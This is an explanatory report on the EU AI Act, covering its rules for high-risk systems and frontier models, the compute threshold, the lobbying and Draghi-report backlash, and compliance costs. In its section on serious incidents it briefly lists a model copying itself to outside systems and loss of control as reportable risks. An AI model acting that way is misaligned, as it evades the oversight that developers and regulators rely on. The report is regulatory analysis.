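# The competitiveness backlash against the EU AI Act and what it did to the rules on frontier models

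## What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Within weeks Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, criticised it in a report on Europe's competitiveness. Over the following year European companies, several national governments and US technology firms argued that it was holding back European industry. The critics got much of what they wanted in July 2026, when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. It is harder to tell whether they also weakened the duties on developers of the most capable models, because those duties are in a different part of the Act and work differently.

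The Act contains two sets of rules. The first governs AI systems, meaning finished products and services, according to what people use them for. The second governs general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a bank offers its customers a chatbot, the chatbot is a system and the language model underneath it is a general-purpose model. The company that developed the model, usually not the bank, is responsible for complying with the second set of rules.

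Both regimes apply to every provider that places a system or model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*). A provider is the company that develops the system or model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The Act exempts military and national-security systems, as well as models built solely for scientific research.

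### Rules for uses of AI

The duties for AI systems grow with the risk of the use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth, on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026.

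Much lighter transparency duties apply to systems that people might mistake for a human or whose output they might mistake for the real thing. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, providers of systems that generate text, sound or pictures to mark the output in a machine-readable way, and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose the fact. The Act sets no specific requirements for most other systems. The European Commission put their share at 85% when it was preparing its proposal for the Act. That forecast predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about today's market, but it indicates how narrow the drafters meant the law to be.

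High-risk AI systems fall between the bans and the transparency duties, and the rules on them caused most of the trouble. A system can be high-risk because it matches one of the specific uses that Annex III of the Act lists under eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Being used in a sensitive area does not make a system high-risk by itself, and much of the software in a police station, for example, has nothing to do with the listed uses.

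Take a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives CV screening as an instance. The vendor cannot escape by pointing out that a recruiter has the last word. Under draft guidelines from the Commission, which Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, summarises for employers, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The software company that sells the tool is its provider, and before the first sale it must:

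- run a risk management system, which here means looking for ways the ranking could harm applicants, for instance by marking down older people, and reducing them;
- check the quality of the data behind the tool;
- draw up technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- write instructions for use, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it;
- meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
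- put the tool through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles, and register the tool in an EU database.

The vendor's obligations continue after the sale. It must have a quality management system, keep its documentation for ten years, and take corrective action if the tool turns out not to comply.

The employer that buys the tool is a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Its duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are lighter than the vendor's. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using such a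 system on them. If the tool also affects existing staff, for example in promotion decisions, the employer must first inform them and their representatives. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the vendor and the authorities.

These rules apply regardless of how powerful the underlying technology is. A simple statistical model that sorts CVs can be high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that drafts holiday itineraries is not. A small software firm could therefore face every requirement listed above, and many European companies that had never trained a large model had reason to complain about the Act.

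### Rules for general-purpose models

The second regime regulates the model itself, whatever its eventual use. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its model guidelines adds that a model can meet this test without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting it.

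The European Commission's *Article 53* text sets four duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. And it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Only the last two duties apply to a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) public.

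These are duties to document and disclose. A provider could satisfy all four with a dangerous model.

Article 55 contains the safety requirements, which apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, those with the most advanced capabilities. The open-source exemption does not cover these models. The Act defines systemic risk as risk that stems specifically from these high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The European Commission counts loss of control over the model among such risks.

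Article 55 sets out four duties, the frontier obligations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Finally, it must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

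The European Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents broadly. These incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Commission also counts serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself to outside systems.

Article 55 does not specify any particular test, any level of risk above which a company must hold back a model, or the number of days a company has to report an incident. It relies mostly on terms like "adequate" and "state of the art", which someone has to define. These gaps matter as much for the later dispute as the requirements themselves.

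### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Article 51 determines which models fall under Article 55. It classifies a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent in capability or impact. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications). The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives that threshold.

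Developers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model; tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Now take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024:

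6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model of this size reaches the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would use about 6.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations and stay below it.

The formula tends to give a lower bound because it covers only the main training run, whereas the Act counts cumulative compute. The European Commission also includes the operations used to generate artificial training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. Providers may choose how to estimate compute. The Commission's guidelines describe two methods, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Epoch AI, a research institute, illustrates the second by adding up the operations layer by layer.

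A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold. The provider can then argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as evidence for this, because in its view a model still presents a risk even when a safeguard reduces it. The frontier obligations apply while the Commission considers the case.

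Companies that modify someone else's model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if the change is significant, and its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the Llama model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

Draghi's report criticized the Act's fixed compute threshold because some state-of-the-art models already exceeded it. This is an odd objection, since the threshold was meant to cover the leading models. The stronger objection is that it may still cover models after they have ceased to lead. Epoch AI concludes from its forecasts of training compute that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold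 when technical progress makes that necessary, and a provider can contest the presumption that applies to its model.

### Standards and codes of practice

The AI Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators using this method have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following a harmonised standard is optional, but once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that the authorities then have to prove that the product breaks the law, and the company no longer has to prove that it complies.

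This matters a great deal to the vendor of the CV tool, because the Act requires it to manage risk and ensure accuracy, and a standard would specify how in terms an engineer can use. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to cover ten areas, all about high-risk AI systems, but the work ran late. In the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council accept that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. On this point the Act's critics had a solid case, which did not depend on whether the law's aims were excessive.

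artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page shows that harmonised standards can also cover general-purpose models, but the standards under way do not. Until a standard for these models exists, providers may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the code, with companies and other interested groups taking part, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security spells out the obligations for frontier models.

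The code gives a company less protection than a standard would, because it creates no presumption of conformity. A provider that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must satisfy the Commission that its own methods are adequate. But the code is unusually important because Article 55 is so brief. The code does far more than the statute to determine how many tests a company runs, what it records and when it reports an incident, so lobbyists could hope to lighten the frontier obligations without changing the law.

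### The original timetable

Legislators scheduled the Act to take effect in stages over two and a half years. The dates below follow the Commission's guidance and Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, which preserves the 2024 wording.

| Original date | Rules that were to apply | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems |
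| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models placed on the market from this date; governance rules | Providers of general-purpose models; national governments |
| 2 August 2026 | High-risk systems under Annex III; transparency duties; fines for model providers | Providers and deployers of systems; the Commission as enforcer |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I; Articles 53 and 55, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Product manufacturers; providers of older models |

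The Digital Omnibus later moved the two dates for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, and left the dates for models alone.

The original schedule softened the model rules before any amendment, because providers had duties for a year that nobody could enforce. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* noted at the time that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026, when it also gained its powers to demand documents and test models.

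The extra time for older models can also apply to newer products, because the European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model. If a product launched under a new name in 2026 comes from the same run as a model that the provider put on the market before August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a product qualifies, because the answer may depend on unpublished details of the training.

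### How the EU changes a law

Amending the Act takes the same steps as passing it did. The Commission proposes a text. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each examine it and may propose changes. According to the European Parliament, both must approve an identical text before it can become law. To agree on one, negotiators from the two institutions meet with the Commission in talks known as trilogues and work out a compromise, which Parliament and Council then formally adopt. The procedure allows up to three readings, but the Council reports that more than 85% of laws pass at the first.

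The Digital Omnibus followed this pattern. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and Parliament had already agreed the text with the Council when it adopted its first-reading position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026). The old dates remain binding until such a law takes effect, regardless of political promises. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have applied.

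Some parts of the model regime are easier to change than others. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The code of practice is not legislation, and the Commission intends to consider updating it at least every two years. Changing the duties in Articles 53 and 55 requires the full legislative procedure, with a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

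## Early opposition to the model rules and the Draghi report, 2023 to 2024

Companies and governments opposed the duties on AI models well before those duties became law. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt mainly with uses of AI. In June 2023, seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, the European Parliament adopted a version that added obligations for "foundation models", then the usual term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament's text would have required every developer of such a model, including open-source developers, to assess and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

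### The open letter of June 2023

About two weeks later, on 30 June, more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, published an open letter to the EU institutions, as Fortune (2023) reported. In the letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they complained that Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases" and burden companies with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They predicted that innovative firms would leave, that investors would pull their money out of European AI, and that a "critical productivity gap" would open between Europe and the United States. They gave no figures for any of these claims. Executives were thus making the competitiveness case against the model rules more than a year before Draghi's report.

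They also conceded that a duty of care in developing models, standard labels for AI-generated content and safety testing before release were requirements "that must be enforced". But they objected to fixing the details in a statute. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the rest to a dedicated EU body of experts, which would adapt the requirements in dialogue with business as the risks became clearer. The Act that eventually passed is fairly close to this. Article 55 has four short duties, the AI Office supervises compliance, and a code that companies helped to draft supplies most of the detail.

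Most of the signatories, including the heads of Carrefour, Danone and Pernod Ricard, ran companies that would buy AI rather than build large models. But all three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up only a few months old that had yet to release a model, also signed. So did Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The list includes the chairman and the chief executive of the German AI Association, but nobody from Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that was then Germany's best-known developer of language models.

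### The paper from Paris, Berlin and Rome

By the autumn, negotiators were moving towards a compromise. Parliament and Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, proposed a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, the stricter rules would have required adversarial testing before release and an external audit of the model and its data afterwards. The talks broke down on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected the proposal. Agence Europe called their refusal a U-turn. It gave them leverage because Parliament would soon dissolve for the 2024 elections, and the whole law could have failed without a deal before then.

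A week later, Germany, France and Italy (2023) set out their alternative in a joint paper. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate those rather than the technology itself. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and any two-tier system, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was small, requiring each developer to define and publish a model card, which describes what a model can do and where its limits are. The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. A European body would draw up guidelines, and a company would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

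Under this plan, an authority could have required a company to describe its model, but could hardly have required it to test the model or reduce the risks it found.

The three governments objected to tiers even though a tiered system would have spared most European developers. The Decoder reports that an earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, mainly American ones, and that the governments feared this would reduce trust in smaller European firms. Customers might prefer a model that had gone through the stricter regime. That worry is reasonable, but it supports equal treatment only if the common rules are very light. If the governments had expected demanding rules for everyone, they would have wanted the exemption.

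The plan also did not reduce the burden on European business as a whole. Fortune (2023) noted in late November that the three governments still wanted stricter rules for companies that provide high-risk applications. These companies often build on someone else's model and cannot inspect how the developer trained it. If the developer has no obligations to them, they are responsible for faults they cannot find. European firms therefore disagreed with one another, and Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, mapped their positions on 1 December. Mistral complained loudly about the compliance burden, and other model developers opposed the two tiers through the trade association DigitalEurope. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology businesses, wanted requirements for model developers.

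Press reports at the time linked the French position to Mistral and the German one to Aleph Alpha. The joint paper would have served both companies' interests. Mistral's lobbying is also on public record, from its founders' signatures in June to the complaints in November. There is less public evidence of lobbying by Aleph Alpha. The evidence doesn't show that either company changed its government's position. Ministers who wanted a European alternative to OpenAI had their own reasons to protect the two firms.

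### What the December compromise conceded

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Act as adopted contains the substance of that deal, which can be compared with what each side had asked for.

| Issue | Parliament and the Spanish presidency | Germany, France and Italy | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties | Codes of conduct; only model cards mandatory | Binding duties, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance |
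| Separate tier for the strongest models | Yes | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Yes, before release | No requirement | Yes, but the Act prescribes no particular test |
| External audit after release | Yes | No requirement | No requirement |

The three governments lost on the main points. The Act has two tiers and binding duties, and the Commission can fine a provider without waiting for repeated breaches of a code. The code of conduct they had wanted in place of legal duties became a code of practice that explains how to meet them. This was a limited concession, because companies could refuse the code but still had to comply with the law.

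The rules were weakened more when compared with Parliament's text of June 2023. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to assess and reduce risks. The compromise reserved those duties for the top tier and left other developers with the lighter duties of Article 53. It also exempted open-source models below the top tier from half of these lighter duties, which suited Mistral, whose first models were open. The top tier's threshold of 10^25 operations was high for its time. Most estimates in December 2023 put OpenAI's GPT-4 above it, but no European model. The first wave of opposition therefore narrowed the model rules considerably by freeing smaller developers from the duties to assess and reduce risks. For companies at the frontier, the main requirement dropped was the external audit.

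### Draghi's diagnosis

A more authoritative attack followed in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, presented his report on the future of European competitiveness. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, had asked him to write it (Marcelin, 2025, *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, European Parliamentary Research Service). The report covers energy, defence, medicines, chips and much else, and only a small part of it concerns the AI Act.

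*The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024) starts with the EU's labour productivity, which rose from 22% of the US level in 1945 to 95% in 1995 but has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes most of this divergence to the main information and communications industries. Without them, productivity grew by 0.6% a year in the EU and 0.8% in the US between 2000 and 2019. He argues that Europe missed the first digital revolution and is about to miss the second, noting that about 70% of the foundation models developed since 2017 came from the United States.

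Draghi attributes the gap mostly to slow, structural causes. Carmakers have dominated Europe's spending on research and innovation for twenty years, while in the US the top spenders shifted from car and drug companies to software companies. Few European universities are among the world's best, and companies that expand beyond their home country face different national rules. Venture capital is also scarcer, with an estimated $8 billion invested in AI in the EU in 2023, against $68 billion in the US. Regulation is one cause among several, and the AI Act cannot have started a gap that began to open in the mid-1990s.

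### The argument against digital regulation

A single paragraph in the innovation chapter of *The future of European competitiveness* made the report famous among critics of the Act. In it, Draghi writes that the EU has around 100 "tech-focused laws" and over 270 regulators "active in digital networks". Many of the laws, he argues, take a precautionary approach, dictating business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never occur. National authorities add their own requirements, so companies face different rules in each country. Limits on storing and processing data also make it hard to assemble large data sets for training AI. In his view, only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can therefore afford to comply, and young firms may decide not to operate in Europe at all.

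The Draghi report's counts of laws and regulators are weaker evidence than they look. The count of laws comes from a factsheet by Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. The count of regulators, which averages ten per member state, comes from a mapping by the consultancy Cullen International. The report's chapter on broadband uses the same count to illustrate the burden on telephone and internet operators, who face different national rules on matters such as wiretapping and emergency services. An AI developer will have little to do with most of these regulators, and the count does not measure the burden of the AI Act, whose model rules have one supervisor for the whole EU.

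In the chapter on computing and AI, Draghi also criticises the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He calls their ambitions "commendable", but warns that the two laws are complex, may overlap or contradict each other, and could shut European companies out of early AI innovation. There is real evidence for this warning on the GDPR, but almost none on the AI Act. The GDPR lets national governments set their own rules in 15 areas, and one study that Draghi cites found that the law led EU companies to cut data storage by 26% and data processing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. Draghi points to a later chapter for details of the overlap between the two laws, but that chapter's three case studies are sustainability reporting, the GDPR and packaging waste.

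Draghi had not shown where the overlaps between the AI Act and other EU laws were, but a later study gives the complaint about overlap more support. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examined the Act alongside the GDPR, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act at the request of the European Parliament's industry committee. They concluded that each law is well targeted on its own but that together they create significant complexity.

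### Testing the example of the threshold

As an example of excessive precaution, the Draghi report names the extra requirements for general-purpose models above the compute threshold. This direct criticism of the frontier obligations was important for later events, but it fits the report's surrounding argument poorly. Draghi's concern is that rules burden young European firms most, yet the threshold exempts any firm that has not trained a very large model, and the duties above it dictate few specific practices. Draghi could instead have cited the rules for high-risk systems, which require a small vendor to complete a long list of steps before selling anything.

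How many European companies did the threshold affect? Draghi names none. The only plausible candidate in September 2024 was Mistral, which had released Mistral Large 2 in July. That model has 123 billion parameters. Mistral did not disclose how many tokens it used for training, but if it used as many as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, the usual formula gives:

6 × (1.23 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 1.15 × 10^25

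This is just over the threshold, and the model would have stayed under it with fewer than about 13.6 trillion training tokens. Aleph Alpha's new model of August 2024, Pharia-1-LLM-7B, had only about 7 billion parameters. Even with as much data as Meta used, training it would have taken a fifteenth of the computation set as the threshold.

The Draghi report doesn't estimate the cost of crossing the 10^25 threshold, but it can be calculated roughly. If a company trains on Nvidia H100 chips, the standard choice in 2024, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of two to three dollars per chip-hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million. This covers only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The company would also have to meet the frontier obligations, though a careful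 developer would do some of what they require anyway.

The closest comparison in the report is the GDPR, for which Draghi cites compliance costs of up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large organisations. The comparison is loose, because the frontier obligations are quite different. But if they cost anything like the upper figure, they would add heavily to the budget of a company that had only just crossed the threshold for them, and very little to that of a company with a billion-dollar training run, which Draghi expected soon. On this estimate, Draghi's argument holds for one European company near the threshold, but it gives no reason to relieve OpenAI or Google of the obligations.

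The threshold has not changed since, including under the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main argument for raising it is that it covers models that are no longer among the most advanced. This matters particularly for Europe, because a company that is catching up will reach the threshold years after its American rivals did. The argument against raising it is that better training methods let a developer get more capability out of 10^25 operations in 2026 than in 2023, so a model at the threshold may be more dangerous than the models the drafters had in mind.

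Which argument is stronger depends on the purpose of the duties. If they are meant to monitor the companies with the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models improve. The Act leans toward this view, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But if the duties exist because certain capabilities are dangerous no matter who has them, it matters little how many other companies have them, and a fixed threshold is too lenient.

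### What Draghi recommended, and what others took from it

Most of Draghi's recommendations on AI concern funding and computing power. He proposed that the EU expand its network of public supercomputers and open it to start-ups, in some cases in exchange for shares in the companies. He also proposed that the EU fund AI models for ten industries, including cars, energy and pharmaceuticals, using data that European companies would pool under protection from antitrust law. He did not propose repealing the AI Act, delaying it or changing the threshold.

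On regulation Draghi asked for milder things:

- harmonised national "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision;
- consistent application of the GDPR across the member states, and the removal of its overlaps with the AI Act;
- simpler rules, especially for small and medium-sized firms;
- a regular, fast review of the main laws on AI, for example every three years, because the technology can quickly make them obsolete.

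One of Draghi's recommendations could have affected the obligations on frontier models. He wanted the EU to study how digital regulation affects small companies, with the aim of excluding them from rules that only large companies can comply with. Article 55 applies based on a model's capabilities, regardless of the company's size, and a start-up with few employees but wealthy investors can train a model with systemic risk. An exemption based on company size would therefore have exempted such a start-up from the frontier rules, a possibility Draghi did not discuss.

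The Draghi report acknowledges an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. The safeguards it considers protect fundamental rights and product safety. It weighs the burden of the frontier rules without discussing the risks that Article 55 is meant to address, such as loss of control over a model. The list of those Draghi consulted may help explain this omission. It includes Mistral, Google, Meta and Amazon, as well as trade unions and the European consumers' organisation, but all eight non-governmental organisations on it work on the environment or the climate.

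Draghi's own tone varied with the occasion. On 17 September 2024 he told the European Parliament that removing hurdles for start-ups was "not about deregulation" but about balancing caution and innovation. He also urged Europe to stop trying to restrain AI and learn how to benefit from it. A few days earlier, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) had quoted him as saying of the EU's laws on privacy and AI that "we are self-destructing, we are killing our companies".

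ITIF, a think tank in Washington, went further in *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), arguing that the EU would do best to rescind the AI Act and start again with narrower rules. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, summarized Draghi's report as claiming that Europe's way of regulating technology harms its companies more than it helps them, although Draghi had made no such comparison. Ioannis Lianos, a competition law scholar, describes how commentators similarly used the report to support their existing criticism of EU antitrust enforcement and digital regulation.

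Inside the EU, the report's main effect was to create a mandate for simplifying laws. Marcelin traces the Commission's later proposals to ease digital laws to the report, but doubts that simpler laws will be enough to boost innovation. Draghi also became more specific in September 2025, when, according to Bertuzzi (2025), he backed pausing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. His report had instead used the compute threshold as its example.

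## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in AI

Draghi and the other critics of the AI Act based their argument on an undisputed gap between Europe and the United States in AI, but they had less evidence that regulation caused it. Most of that evidence concerns other laws or the rules for high-risk systems, and very little concerns the obligations for frontier models.

### The size and age of the gap

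Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a research institute at Stanford University, gives these figures for 2025:

| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Private investment in generative AI | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Newly funded AI companies | 1,953 | 161 | 639 |
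| Respondents whose organisation uses AI | 90% (North America) | 88% (Greater China) | 91% |

"Europe" here includes the United Kingdom, which released one of the two models. The other was French. Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so small differences in the count mean little, but 50 to 2 is a large difference.

Investors put nearly 14 times as much money into American AI companies as into European ones, yet only about three times as many American companies were newly funded. Europeans start AI companies but rarely get very large investments. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, almost twice the total for all of Europe.

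The gap in computing capacity is also wide. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, though the count ignores their size. *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (Martens, 2024), a paper for the think tank Bruegel, prices the 600,000 Nvidia chips that Meta reportedly had for AI at $18 billion. The EU's public supercomputer network had a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027.

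European businesses seem to use AI about as much as American ones do. The survey in the table, by the consultancy McKinsey, relies on what respondents say about their own organisations. The EU's statistics office finds far lower use across all companies with at least ten employees, but The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reports that the share using AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The arrival of tools like ChatGPT probably explains most of the increase. Still, if the Act had frightened businesses away from AI, use would probably not have more than doubled in these years.

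Most of the gap in development existed before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Martens reports that EU companies attracted only 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of that year. Stanford HAI's totals imply that American AI companies received about $471 billion of private investment from 2013 to the end of 2024, 19 times the amount for Germany and France combined. The leading models were already American too. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules for models, lists six companies that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by late 2023, of which five were American, one was Chinese and none was European.

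The investment gap widened sharply after the Act took effect. Private investment in AI grew by 160% in the United States in 2025 and by 7% in Europe, so the ratio between them rose from under 6 to nearly 14 in one year. The American boom accounts for almost all of the change. The United Kingdom is a useful comparison because it has no equivalent of the AI Act. British companies attracted $5.9 billion in 2025, more than French companies ($4.4 billion) or German ones ($3.9 billion), but only about 2% of the American total. The comparison is less informative about European regulation in general, since Britain kept its own version of the GDPR.

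### Estimates for high-risk systems, and a misquotation

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that the obligations for high-risk systems would cost their providers at most €100 million to €500 million a year in total, plus about €100 million for verification. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats these figures and notes that they were based on the assumption that harmonised standards would be available.

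A much larger estimate, €31 billion over five years, became better known. Mueller published it in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, and also predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. The underlying figure, compliance costs equal to 17% of the investment in an AI system, came from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies did for the Commission.

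*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the think tank CEPS, objected that CEPS's 17% figure applied much more narrowly. The Center for Data Innovation had probably multiplied 17% by a high forecast of all AI investment in the EU, whereas CEPS had assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk and bear the cost. The full 17% also applied only to a company that met none of the requirements already, such as checking that its system is accurate.

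Correcting the first error alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion over five years, or about €620 million a year. This is close to the top of the Commission's own range, which is €600 million including verification. The Commission drew on the CEPS study, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably dispute its 10% assumption and that true costs might be higher or lower. But nobody has defended applying the costs of high-risk systems to all AI spending. A figure of €31 billion appeared again in March 2026 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), in which the head of the trade association DigitalEurope called for lighter rules for makers of machines and medical devices.

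### The bill for a small firm

Some companies have more reason to complain than the averages suggest. Suppose the vendor of the CV-ranking tool has 20 employees, annual sales of €2 million, no other product and no quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting what it sells). CEPS estimated that setting up such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it €71,400 a year. The Commission estimated that documentation and providing information would cost about €8,000 per AI system, which this report treats as a yearly cost.

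| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: set up the quality system, write the documentation | €201,000 | €338,000 |
| Years 2 to 5: maintain both, at €79,400 a year | €317,600 | €317,600 |
| Total over five years | €518,600 | €655,600 |

The vendor would spend 10% to 17% of its sales on compliance in the first year and 5% to 7% over five years. Costs of that size could determine whether the product is worth selling. The estimate leaves out some work, such as checking the training data and designing the tool so that a person can oversee it.

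Many firms would pay less. A company that already has a quality system would avoid most of the cost, and a second high-risk product could share the first one's procedures. But much of the cost is fixed, so a competitor with sales of €200 million would pay the same €338,000 at most, or 0.17% of its sales. Draghi's complaint that only larger companies can afford to comply is therefore partly justified for the high-risk rules. The Act originally allowed only firms with fewer than ten employees to use a simplified quality system, and the Commission later proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized firms.

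### The bill for a frontier model

The Future Society made the same kind of estimate for model developers in December 2023, using the European Parliament's stricter draft. It assumed a developer would hire five more people at San Francisco salaries for at least three months, pay outside evaluators twice because the model would fail the first evaluation, and set up a quality system.

For a model trained with 10^25 operations, compliance would cost about €980,000: €483,000 for internal evaluations, €138,000 for external ones and €360,000 for paperwork and the quality system. That would add 0.42% to the total investment in such a model, which The Future Society put at €234 million. At 10^26 operations, compliance would cost €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of almost €2 billion.

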